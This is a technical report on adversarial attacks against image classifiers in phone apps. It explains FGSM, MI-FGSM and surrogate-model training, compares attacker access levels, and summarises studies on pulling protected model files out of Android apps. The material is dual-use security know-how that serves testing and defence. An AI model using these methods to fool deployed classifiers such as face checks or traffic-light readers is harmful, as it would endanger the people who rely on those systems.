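# Transfer, Score-Based and Decision-Based Attacks on Mobile Image Classifiers: Access Needed and Success Rates Compared

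## Image classifiers on phones and how small changes to an image mislead them

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows, choosing from a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose constants (the weights) come from training on labelled pictures. Many now run inside phone apps, where they check faces, read bank cards or spot traffic lights through a dashboard camera. An attacker can often make a classifier return the wrong class by changing a picture so slightly that a person sees nothing wrong. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

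The best-known methods for making an adversarial image need full access to the network. Others use only the network's outputs. In *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried both kinds on a collection of 245 distinct models from Android apps.

### One photo's path through an app

An app that tells a red traffic light from a green one receives the camera image as a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. In an ordinary 8-bit image, these are whole numbers from 0 to 255.

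The app cannot pass this grid straight to the model, because a model accepts only one size of input. The sample classifier that Google offers developers for testing takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. So the app first shrinks the photo, and rotates it if the user held the phone sideways. It then normalizes the numbers, which means converting them to the scale used in training. Google's *Adding metadata to LiteRT models* describes the usual method for one common family of phone models, which is to subtract 127.5 and then divide by 127.5. Black (0) becomes −1, full brightness (255) becomes 1, and a pixel value of 200 becomes about 0.57.

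The model turns those numbers into one score per class, or 1,000 scores in Google's sample. In many apps the scores are probabilities between 0 and 1, though some models return raw numbers that still need converting. Google's *Image Classifier*, a ready-made component that handles the whole sequence, returns a ranked list of classes with their scores. The developer can limit the list to the top few classes or drop those below a chosen score.

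Finally, the app acts on the result. In the traffic-light code that Deng and colleagues use as an example, the app picks the class with the highest score, discards the scores and shows a red, green or yellow picture. The winning class without its score is called the hard label. Apps differ in how much of this process an outsider can read, and that determines which attacks the outsider can use.

### What sets phone models apart

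Image classifiers made for phones are small. The standard example is MobileNet, which Howard, Zhu and colleagues designed for devices with little computing power (*MobileNets*, 2017). Image networks are built largely from convolutions, which slide small filters across the picture. An ordinary convolution filters every channel of its input and combines the results in one step. MobileNet first applies one 3 × 3 filter to each channel, then mixes the channels with a 1 × 1 convolution, which takes eight to nine times less computation. It has 4.2 million weights and classifies 70.6% of images correctly on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. The same network with ordinary convolutions has 29.3 million weights and classifies 71.7% correctly. VGG16, a popular server network, is 32 times larger than MobileNet and only slightly more accurate.

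MobileNet was the most-used model in the Android collection, but testers will also meet other kinds of network. One is Hugging Face's *deit_tiny_patch16_224*, a phone-ready vision transformer with 5.7 million weights.

Models that run on phones also come in their own file formats. TensorFlow Lite was the most common in the Android collection, used by 128 of the 245 distinct models. Google has since renamed it LiteRT (Google, *LiteRT overview*), so older papers and current documentation use different names for the same system. Its .tflite files contain the network's structure and weights, and often the list of class names.

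Then there is quantization, which means storing a model's numbers at low precision, often as 8-bit integers. A weight normally takes 32 bits, so MobileNet's 4.2 million weights fill about 17 megabytes; at 8 bits they fill about 4. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* gives the rule for reading a stored integer back:

real value = (integer − zero point) × scale

The scale is the size of one integer step, and the zero point is the integer that stands for zero. For the input of a quantized MobileNet, Google lists a scale of 0.0078125 (that is, 1/128) and a zero point of 128. The pixel value 200 from above, normalized to 0.5686, becomes 0.5686 ÷ 0.0078125 + 128 = 200.8, which rounds to 201. Reading 201 back gives 0.5703. The small discrepancy is the price of quantization, and the network pays a similar price on its weights and at each layer. (Deng and colleagues print this pair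 of values with the names exchanged, as a zero point of 0.0078125 and a scale of 128. Anyone reusing them has to swap them back.)

Quantization is common. Of the 587 model files that Deng and colleagues could load outside the apps that contained them, counting copies of the same model, 238 were quantized. The rounding in quantization might remove some of an attacker's small changes, but whether it does has to be measured.

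The last difference is where the model is stored. A cloud service keeps its model on its own servers and sends back answers. An app with a built-in model ships the model file to every user, so the file leaves the developer's control. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI that runs on phones, traces most of the new risks to this loss of control. Some developers encrypt the file or otherwise make it hard to access.

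### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one, and f(x) for the label the classifier gives to x. Suppose f(x) is correct. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The first condition is that the label changes. The second limits the size of the change to the image to at most ε, the perturbation budget. The double bars denote a norm, which summarizes all the pixel changes as one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so under ℓ∞ an attacker can change every value in the image by up to ε.

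The attack on the Android models used ε = 16/255. Papers usually put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, where one 8-bit step is 1/255, so this limit lets each value change by up to 16 steps in either direction. A value of 200 can become anything from 184 to 216, but a value of 250 can rise only to 255, the 8-bit maximum.

Differences in rounding and scale can make comparisons of ε misleading. The paper also writes its budget of 16/255 as 0.06, but the value is closer to 0.063, and a tester who enters 0.06 allows only 15 whole steps. The normalization described earlier stretches pixel values over the range −1 to 1, so the same 16 steps amount to about 0.125 on that scale.

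The other common norm is ℓ2, the straight-line distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It limits the total change and lets the attacker choose how to spread it. With an ℓ2 budget of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker could change a single 8-bit value from 0 to 255. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image, the same budget would change each by about two-thirds of one 8-bit step. Success rates measured under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ therefore aren't directly comparable, even when the two values of ε are similar.

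Either norm is a rough proxy for whether a person would still see the same thing. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used a budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, four times the Android figure, and argued that people can still read the digits easily. On a photograph it used 0.007, a change too small to see.

Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the label to any wrong class, such as when a red light is classified as green, yellow or no light at all. A targeted attack has to produce one class chosen in advance, such as green. Targeted attacks are harder, and Deng and colleagues report untargeted results in their main comparison.

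### The gradient, and an attack in one step

An attacker with full access to the network can use calculus to find, with very little computation, a small change that is likely to mislead it.

Training a network uses a loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct class a high score and large when it doesn't. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if one number increased slightly while the others stayed fixed. In training, those numbers are the weights, and the training program adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the slopes for the pixels instead, as lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe. This list has one entry per pixel value and shows whether to raise or lower each value to increase the loss. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes the whole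 list in one backward pass through the network.

Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the weights, y the correct label, and ∇ₓJ the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function reduces each slope in the gradient to +1 or −1, so the attacker moves every pixel value by the full budget, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. If an image had only three values, with slopes 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and the budget were 0.06, FGSM would change the values by +0.06, −0.06 and +0.06. The loss would rise by about 0.06 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.048. An ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, so making a smaller change where the slope is weak would not allow a larger change elsewhere.

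Small changes to a few pixels have little effect on a classifier's output, but Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by noting that an image has many pixels, so the small effects can add up. In a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, changing each of n inputs by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by ε × m × n, where m is the average weight size. With 150,528 inputs, weights of size 0.001 and an ε of 16/255, the shift is about 9.4. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the output by about 0.02, because the positive and negative changes mostly cancel. This is why a classifier can correctly label a grainy photo and still fail on a cleaner-looking one that somebody has altered to mislead it.

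FGSM takes only one step but can greatly increase a classifier's error rate. A simple logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong after an attack with a budget of 0.25. The method is exact for a model this simple and approximate for deeper networks, but at a budget of 0.1 it still raised the error rate of one small convolutional network to 87% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photos. In the most famous demonstration, the attack changed a network's prediction from panda, with 58% confidence, to gibbon, with 99% confidence.

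The linear explanation of FGSM assumes that a deep network behaves like a weighted sum all the way from the original image to the altered one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found instead that the two images lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the slope changes more often along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The attack can still work because it only needs the gradient at the original image to remain a fair guide to the network's behavior a short distance away. Later methods rely less on that initial gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD), for instance, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

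### White-box and black-box attacks

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker knows the network's structure and weights. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), also includes knowledge of the training data in its definition. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of black-box attacks, requires only the structure and weights, which are all that FGSM needs. This report uses the survey's definition.

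In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge. They can usually still query the target model, sending one input and reading back one output per query. Having the model file does not always help, because some phone formats can compute outputs but do not provide gradients. Black-box attacks fall into three main families.

- A **transfer attack** makes adversarial examples on a surrogate model, which the attacker controls, and sends them to the target in the hope that it makes the same mistake.
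- A **score-based attack** sends the target many variants of an image and uses the scores that come back to work out which changes help.
- A **decision-based attack** also searches by repeated queries, but with only the hard labels to steer by.

### Two meanings of "success rate"

Published tests of these attacks report two different percentages, often under the same name. The sample success rate is the share of test images on which one attack works against one model. The model success rate is the share of models in a collection that count as defeated, meaning that an attack works on more than a set share of their test images. Deng and colleagues drew 50 random images per class for each model and counted the model as defeated if an attack worked on 80% of them.

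In an invented example, a tester runs attacks P and Q on five models, with 100 images for each model.

| | Images fooled by P | Images fooled by Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95 | 79 |
| Model 2 | 82 | 79 |
| Model 3 | 78 | 78 |
| Model 4 | 40 | 76 |
| Model 5 | 10 | 75 |
| Average sample success rate | 61% | 77% |
| Model success rate, 80% threshold | 40% | 0% |

Q succeeds on more images overall than P, but it defeats no models because it falls just short of the threshold on each one. P defeats more models even though it fails badly on two. If the threshold were lowered to 75%, Q would defeat all five models and P only three.

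## Establishing what an attacker can see

A test of a classifier starts with a written statement of the attacker's access: what they can send to the model, what it returns, and what they have beforehand. Without this statement, success rates are hard to compare. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 attacks on image classifiers and found that some papers had compared a new method with older ones that had less information. When they gave one of the older attacks a surrogate model, the newer paper's claim to have beaten it no longer held.

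### Five levels of access

At the lowest level of access, the attacker has no contact with the target before sending the finished image, so they have to make it using only a surrogate model.

An attacker who receives only hard labels, such as "match" or "no match" from a face-recognition app, can still test altered images and see whether the label changes. Scores provide more information because they can rise and fall as the image changes, even when the label stays the same.

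Many services return scores for only the top few classes, which Suya and colleagues treat as a separate level of access. Even one score gives an attacker more information than a label alone, but attacks don't yet make good use of it. Their review found only one attack designed for this case. They then adapted a stronger score-based attack to use only the top score, but an attack that used only hard labels mostly beat it across 100,000 queries. A tester who receives partial scores should therefore run decision-based attacks as well.

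With the model file, an attacker can run the network on their own computer, read every score and inspect the structure and weights. An inference-only file, such as the TensorFlow Lite models in the Android collection, does not provide gradients, but *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models* (2024) and *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describe ways to rebuild phone models in a form that does.

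| Access | What the attacker learns | Attacks this adds |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | Nothing before sending the finished image | Transfer from a surrogate built without the target's answers |
| Hard labels | The winning class for each query | Decision-based attacks; transfer from a surrogate trained on the target's labels |
| Scores | A number for some or all classes | Score-based attacks; transfer from a surrogate trained on the target's scores |
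| Inference-only model file | All scores, plus the structure and weights | Transfer from a surrogate chosen to resemble the file |
| Gradients | The slope of the loss for every pixel value | White-box attacks such as FGSM and PGD |

Each row also permits the attacks in the rows above it. Someone who receives scores can always ignore them and use the labels.

### The attacker's own data

The table covers two of the axes in Suya and colleagues' proposed taxonomy: whether the attacker can interact with the target, and how detailed the target's feedback is. The taxonomy also covers the quality and quantity of the data the attacker starts with. Quality depends on whether the images and labels overlap with the target's training data completely, partly or not at all. Quantity is either enough to train a useful surrogate or not.

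An attacker who downloads a pretrained model benefits from the images it was trained on without holding any of them, so Suya and colleagues classify such an attack by the model's training data.

Most published work on attacks without queries assumes that the attacker's data completely overlaps with the target's training data, often because the surrogate and target were trained on the same public dataset. The review found no attack designed for an attacker with many images that only partly resemble the target's training data, although it describes this case as perhaps the most relevant in practice.

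Anyone testing an app is also in roughly this position. Deng and colleagues didn't have the developers' training photos, so they worked out each model's class names from the app and searched public datasets and Google Images for matching pictures. Laboratory tests in which both models are trained on ImageNet assume the attacker has better data than that.

### Two attacks with the name "transfer"

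Some papers use "transfer attack" for a method that gets its surrogate model from another source and never queries the target. Others use the term for a method that first queries the target many times and trains the surrogate on the outputs.

The transfer attack in the Android study relies on queries to the target. Deng and colleagues started from ResNet152, a large public network with 60.4 million weights, and trained it to imitate each target, using up to 100,000 queries. Suya and colleagues define a pure transfer attack as one that involves no interaction with the target, and they call an attack that combines a surrogate with queries a hybrid. The older usage counts query-trained surrogates as transfer attacks because researchers originally built surrogates from the target's own answers, before good pretrained models became easy to download.

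Someone who has never run the app can carry out a query-free attack. Training a surrogate on the target's answers requires as much contact with the target as a decision-based attack, and may take more queries. A published transfer result should therefore give the number of queries used to build the surrogate separately from the number used to check the finished images. Attackers can also use queries in other ways, such as trying several surrogates on the target and keeping the one that works best.

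### Why phones blur the levels

The traffic-light app shows its user only a hard label, but its code receives the scores before discarding them. Someone running the app on their own phone can read those scores with instrumentation, which is software that observes and calls functions inside a running program. Deng and colleagues used a similar approach for models they couldn't load outside the apps that contained them. They found the functions that pass data to the model and built a service that could send images to it directly. The traffic-light app is therefore a score target for an attacker who can instrument it, but a hard-label target for one who can see only what it displays.

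An attacker can also query a model much more freely on a phone. A cloud service can charge for each query, limit how many a customer sends, or detect a suspicious pattern. None of this applies to a model that runs offline on the attacker's own device, where the main constraint is time. If each answer took 20 milliseconds, 100,000 queries would take about 33 minutes. At a hypothetical cloud price of $1 per thousand images, the same queries would cost $100 and leave 100,000 entries in the operator's logs. In their attacks on the Android models, Deng and colleagues spent an average of 62 minutes generating adversarial examples for each black-box model, compared with less than 3 minutes for each white-box one.

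Deng and colleagues found 47 apps that required a license or login before the model would run. They couldn't obtain valid credentials for 35 of these, so they couldn't query those models.

Other apps don't run the classifier on the phone. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores. They found 1,468 that ran models on the device and 1,341 that used models from one of three cloud providers, including 182 that did both. Another 109 contained the software to run a model but no model file, so they presumably download one later. A tester needs to establish where the model runs, and which version is in use, before assuming that queries are unlimited.

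### Preparing an attack and delivering it

Deng and colleagues assume that an attacker can install the app on their own phone, take full control of that phone and experiment as much as they like, but can only send an image to the victim's phone.

This limits the attacker less than it sounds, because both phones usually hold the same model. An attacker can send 100,000 queries to their own copy and none to the victim's, and the finished image should work on both if the phones run the same app version and preprocess the image in the same way. An attacker can't test privately against a cloud service, because the test queries and the real attack go to the same operator.

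In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues distinguish three adversaries by what they can access. An input-level adversary controls the data fed to the model. A model-level adversary can read or alter the model file. An execution-level adversary can observe or interfere with the app while it runs.

In their survey, Huang and colleagues consider model-level access often the more practical kind, since developers ship the model file to every user. Execution-level access is practical on the attacker's own phone but a much stronger assumption on someone else's. They rate control of the input as less practical because phone users normally decide what their own cameras see, whereas in cloud attacks sending an input is the easy part.

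An attacker usually prepares an adversarial image using model-level or execution-level access on their own hardware, then needs input-level access to the victim to use it. Many tests demonstrate only the preparation.

Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, similarly distinguish between three attackers of the models built into Apple's operating systems: an ordinary app on the device, someone with full control of the device, and a remote person who can only send content such as a message or photo. The remote sender has the least access, but they argue that this attacker matters most for features like spam filtering and photo analysis.

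For the traffic-light app, a usable access statement might read as follows (the details are invented):

- **Preparation:** own phone, current app version, scores for all four classes, no gradients, 20,000 queries, street photos from public datasets.
- **Delivery:** one printed image in view of another driver's camera, with no feedback and no control over distance or lighting.

A success rate measured under the first line says little about the second unless the tester also tried the printed image.

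### How apps protect their models

Whether a tester can reach the model file depends largely on the developer. Of the 245 distinct models Deng and colleagues studied, 177 were unprotected and in public formats, 60 were in public formats but had some protection, usually encryption, and 8 ran on closed frameworks, private software that outsiders can't use to load a model elsewhere. Deng and colleagues recovered 27 of the 60 protected models in a form they could load. The other 33 and the 8 closed-framework models are the study's 41 query-only models.

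An unprotected file may still need work before it can be tested. Only 21 of the 177 worked without adaptation. For the other 156, the researchers first had to supply details of the input, such as how the app normalizes its images. *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about stolen models generally, that whoever holds the file still has to work out what its inputs and outputs mean.

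The figure of 177 unprotected models out of 245 also understates how often a tester is likely to find protection, because it counts each distinct model once and popular models appear in many apps. Of the 960 copies in the collection, 238 (25%) ran on closed frameworks, compared with 3% of distinct models. Most of the difference comes from SenseTime and Megvii, two companies that sell ready-made recognition software. Four of their models accounted for 216 copies. Counted by copies, the unprotected share falls from 72% to 58%.

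Sun and colleagues ran into the same effect. Of their 1,468 apps with on-device models, 602 (41%) had no encryption. The stores seemed to differ sharply, with 26% of such apps protecting their models on Google Play and 66% on the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant. But when the researchers left out reused copies, the gap nearly disappeared, at 23% of models for Google Play and 26% for the Chinese stores. One encrypted model, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera, turned up in 81 apps. (The paper also says that 77% of individual models were unprotected, but its own counts, 4,254 out of 6,522, give 65%.)

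Encryption has a basic weakness here. The app has to decrypt the model to use it, so a readable copy normally ends up in the phone's memory. How often outsiders can recover that copy is less clear:

| Study | What the researchers tried to recover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Models from apps with encryption | 66% of apps |
| Deng and colleagues | Models from 70 apps with encryption or obfuscation | 13 apps (19%) |
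| *DeMistify* | Models from 1,511 top apps, protected or not | 1,250 apps (83%) |
| *THEMIS* | 21 encrypted models | 19 models (90%) |

The 66% probably describes only the apps that Sun and colleagues ran. Elsewhere they say that a set of 18 recovered models affects 347 apps, about 40% of the 866 with protection. *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) automates the whole process of finding a model in an app and reusing it, so its result covers both easy and hard cases. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied Sun and colleagues' earlier method to the same 21 encrypted models and recovered only 7. The tools evidently make a large difference, so a tester's failure to open an encrypted model doesn't show that a better-equipped attacker would fail too.

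In a newer count, *THEMIS* searched 63,121 Google Play apps and found 403 with TensorFlow Lite models. Of those models, 1,345 were readable and 21 were encrypted. The encrypted share, 1.5%, is much lower than the 2020 figure, but the search method probably explains much of the drop. The search relied on telltale keywords and file names, so it would tend to miss models that developers had tried to hide. When Sun and colleagues checked 100 apps by hand, 24 followed no clear naming convention.

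There is less evidence for iPhones. Agyemang and colleagues found readable weights in 368 of 1,137 model files and related items from Apple's system software. These are Apple's own models, and many are unrelated to images, so the figure is weak evidence about other developers' apps.

Nearly all of this protection aims to stop people from copying a model. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works. About a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial attacks, but none of the defense papers did. Half of the defenses addressed theft of intellectual property. Deng and colleagues also saw no sign that the apps in their collection had any defense against adversarial examples.

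Stronger protection against copying a model would still leave score-based and decision-based attacks possible. A trusted execution environment is a walled-off part of a processor that can keep a model's weights hidden even from someone who controls the rest of the phone. Deng and colleagues found no app that used one for its model, and slow performance has been one obstacle. That obstacle may be shrinking, since *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) measured a slowdown of at most 22% with a newer design from the chip company Arm. But a hidden model must still return outputs to the app. Suya and colleagues use this arrangement as their example of unlimited query access, and suggest that the model may return scores for every class.

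## Testing with transfer attacks

A transfer attack computes its gradients on a surrogate model, so the target only has to classify the finished images. The method therefore works on a model file that only supports inference or on a model that cannot be extracted from its app.

A basic test has four steps:

1. Collect images that the target already classifies correctly.
2. Choose a public network as the surrogate, or train one to imitate the target, and match its classes to the target's.
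3. Use the surrogate's gradients to make one adversarial example from each image, within the perturbation budget, and check that the results fool the surrogate.
4. Save the results as ordinary 8-bit images, send each one to the target once and record the label.

A transfer test measures an attack's success rate on a sample of images. For example, Cao, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Apps*, attacked an app that checks whether fruit is rotten. With the best of 16 surrogates, the app's model misclassified 1,503 of 2,657 altered images, or 56.6%. The tester sends each image only once, because repeatedly adjusting an image based on the target's outputs would be a different kind of attack.

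### Why adversarial examples transfer

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, each assigned to a class, and an adversarial example lies just across a boundary from the original image. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual explanation of transfer, which is that different networks learn similar boundaries around a given image, so a change that crosses the boundary in one network often crosses it in another. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) reports some direct support for this. Surrogates trained to imitate target networks had gradients that correlated with those of the targets, so similar pixel changes tended to raise the loss in both.

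Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, argue that the boundaries are similar because networks trained on the same data come to represent images in similar ways, even when their weights differ. If so, transfer should weaken when the surrogate and the target learn from different pictures and classes. They tested this by collecting about 2 million web photos, training surrogates on a selection of them and attacking networks trained on ImageNet. Four surrogates together lowered the targets' accuracy by 58% to 61%. When four surrogates of the same designs had also learned from ImageNet, the drop was 72%. Shared data evidently helps transfer, but much of the effect remains without it.

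Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the similarity between networks directly in *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*. For pairs of networks, they compared the distance between internal features with the target's accuracy under an FGSM transfer attack. They found a correlation of −0.56 and interpreted it as evidence that similar features help attacks to transfer. But a negative correlation means that accuracy tended to be lower when the features were further apart, and the paper defines lower accuracy as a more successful attack. By that definition, attacks tended to transfer better between networks with less similar features, so the result doesn't support their interpretation.

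### Making examples that transfer: MI-FGSM

An attack that takes many small steps fools the surrogate more reliably than one-step FGSM, but its images often transfer less well. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, describes this as typical of stronger attacks. Dong and colleagues explain it as a form of overfitting. Two networks may have similar decision boundaries overall, but each has its own small irregular regions. An attack that always follows the latest gradient can easily end up in one of those regions, where the image fools only the surrogate.

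Their remedy is the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, or MI-FGSM, which keeps a running total of the gradients and follows that instead. Each step has two parts:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is the correct label, and g is the running total, which starts at zero. The ℓ1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the slopes. Dividing by it gives each step's gradient the same total weight, however steep the loss is. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over. With μ = 0, the attack becomes I-FGSM, the iterative version of FGSM. The attack worked best in Dong and colleagues' tests with μ = 1, which counts old gradients as much as new ones.

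They used a budget of ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale and T = 10 steps of size α = ε/T = 1.6. Ten such steps can't change any pixel value by more than 16, but the program still has to keep values between 0 and 255. With a larger step size, it also has to clip the result back to the budget after each step.

Take an image with only three pixel values, 200, 120 and 60, and initial slopes of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. Their sizes add up to 0.8, so the running total after the first step is 0.625, −0.25 and 0.125, and the pixel values become 201.6, 118.4 and 61.6. Suppose the surrogate now gives slopes of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, whose sizes add up to 0.5. The second step is then:

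| | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old running total | 0.625 | −0.25 | 0.125 |
| New slope | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| New slope ÷ 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| New running total | 1.225 | −0.05 | −0.075 |
| Change | +1.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| New pixel value | 203.2 | 116.8 | 60.0 |

Momentum changes the update to the second value. Its latest slope is positive, so I-FGSM would have started raising it, but the running total is still slightly negative, so MI-FGSM keeps lowering it. The third value reverses direction because its new slope outweighs the old total.

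Dong and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 ImageNet images. These are the sample success rates for examples made on a network called Inception v3:

| Attack | Inception v3 (the surrogate) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 35.6% |

MI-FGSM did about twice as well as I-FGSM on the other networks and no worse on the surrogate. It is less clear why. Its successive steps pointed in more consistent directions, as the overfitting account predicts, but Dong and colleagues note that steadier steps also change the image more in total, which may also help.

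MI-FGSM remains a common reference point, and *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) includes it in its overview of typical attacks. It also worked on a phone model when Cao and colleagues tried seven attack methods on the fruit app, all with the same surrogate. At a budget of 20/255, MI-FGSM had a success rate of 71.5%, compared with 62.9% for the iterative attack without momentum and 48.7% for FGSM. At 4/255, momentum made no difference, with both iterative attacks at about 34%.

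Transforming the input can further reduce the dependence on one surrogate. The method in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) randomly resizes and pads the image before computing gradients, so that the perturbation depends less on the exact position of each pixel.

The second is to attack several surrogates at once. Dong and colleagues average the networks' raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, and compute one gradient from the average. With Inception v3 as the target, single surrogates had success rates between 53.6% and 69.8%, and three together reached 87.9%. Averaging the probabilities or the losses instead was slightly less effective, at 83.3% and 81.9%. All of these networks were trained on ImageNet, which probably raised the success rates. Jalwana and colleagues also saw a gain without shared data, although from a lower base. Moving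 from one two-class surrogate to three increased the drop in the targets' accuracy from 20.5% to 33.6%.

### Training a surrogate on the target's labels

If no public network resembles the target, a tester can train one to imitate it. Papernot and colleagues showed that hard labels are enough, and that the attacker doesn't need a large collection of pictures. Their method is as follows:

1. Collect a small set of images of the right general kind.
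2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train the surrogate on the labelled images.
4. Make a new image from each existing one, moving every pixel value a small step in the direction that most changes the surrogate's score for the label the target gave.
5. Label the new images with the target, add them to the set and train again.

The fourth step concentrates the queries where the surrogate's output changes fastest, which helps the surrogate learn the target's boundaries. Papernot and colleagues had also tried sending the target random noise, but surrogates trained that way learned nothing useful.

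The researchers' main target was a handwritten-digit classifier that they had trained through the online service MetaMind, without seeing its structure or weights. To train a surrogate, they began with 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad and doubled the set each round, reaching 6,400 images after six rounds. The surrogate classified only 67% of standard test digits correctly, yet 78.7% of the adversarial examples made on it fooled MetaMind's model. For a surrogate that started from 150 standard test digits, the figure was 84.2%. Both success rates come from a perturbation budget of 0.3, almost five times the 16/255 of the Android study. People can still read a digit under that much distortion, but the same distortion would be obvious in a photograph.

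Doubling soon requires many queries, so Papernot and colleagues also describe a version that adds a fixed number of images per round after the first few. Starting with the 100 digits, three doublings followed by three rounds of 400 new images would take 2,000 queries in total. Deng and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 queries for each Android model. Quantized targets can need more queries than others.

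Papernot and colleagues attacked the same digit classifier with nine surrogate network designs and got results ranging from 43% to 76%, though they concluded that the choice of surrogate has a limited effect. The worst results came from designs without convolutional layers, and the best came from the design that the target used, which a real attacker might not know.

Cao and colleagues found large differences on a phone model. They trained 16 surrogates on labels from the fruit app, using roughly 10,900 pictures, and attacked the app with each:

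| Surrogate family | Average sample success | Range |
|---|---|---|
| VGG (4 networks) | 51.4% | 47.4–56.6% |
| DenseNet (3) | 37.8% | 36.9–38.9% |
| ResNet (5) | 35.3% | 33.7–37.8% |
| Small networks (4), including MobileNetV2 | 29.4% | 24.0–32.9% |

They suggest that larger networks imitate the target better. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the five ResNets ranged from 18 to 152 layers but differed by only about four points. Similarity of design doesn't explain the ranking either, because the fruit app's model seems to derive from a MobileNet, yet the group that included MobileNetV2 did worst. Cao and colleagues report the same trend on other apps but give figures only for the fruit app. Including a VGG network among the surrogates is a reasonable precaution. Deng and colleagues used ResNet152 against the Android models, so their transfer results may understate what another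 surrogate could have achieved.

### Results on models from real apps

App developers often fine-tune a public network, replacing its last layers and retraining some or all of it on their own pictures. The public network, or parent, is then an obvious surrogate. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, looked for such parents among the TensorFlow Lite models in 62,822 Google Play apps. They set aside the 182 models that used a standard Google package unchanged and compared the remaining 85 layer by layer with Google's public collection, TensorFlow Hub. Of these 85, 43 shared more than 80% of their structure with a public network.

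They then attacked ten of the 43 models, all derived from MobileNet. For each model, they found ten pictures online, used its parent to turn them into adversarial examples, and tested these on the app's model. Across 11 attack methods, an average of 23% of the examples succeeded, compared with 7% when they used a randomly chosen public network instead of the parent. The most effective method averaged 40%. Success rose with the similarity between a model and its parent, with a correlation of 0.93.

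That correlation is good evidence for the shared-representation explanation, but it is probably too high. With a random surrogate, ten of the 11 methods fooled a model that identifies skin cancers on 3 of the 10 images, and all 11 fooled a Pokémon model on 2. Such different methods would be unlikely to produce such similar counts if the attacks were causing the errors. The models may have misclassified those images from the start, and the paper describes no check for this. These two models also had the closest parents and the highest success rates. Subtracting the random-surrogate rate from each model's result lowers the correlation to about 0.76.

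Cao and colleagues attacked the same ten apps without looking at the models' weights. They added code to each app to pass pictures to its model and record the labels, then trained a VGG11 surrogate on the results. With MI-FGSM and a budget of 12/255, sample success averaged 66.60% and ranged from 34.98% to 91.10%. They chose 12/255 because they considered changes of 16/255 or more visible, so their budget is stricter than the Android study's.

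An untrained surrogate, a public network that had learned nothing from the target, worked on only 5 of the 10 apps. Matching each model to its public parent did better, with an average success rate of about 39% under the same settings, and beat the trained surrogate on two apps. The comparison slightly favors the trained surrogates because Cao and colleagues picked VGG11 and the budget after seeing what worked on the fruit app, one of the ten.

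*Smart App Attack* combines the two approaches. In this 2022 paper, Huang and Chen start from the app model's public parent and retrain it as a surrogate with two classes. One is the class they want the app to miss, such as a stop sign. The other is another class from the app, ideally the one the app most often confuses with it. They also use the model file to identify which layers the developer left unchanged, and leave the same layers unchanged in the surrogate.

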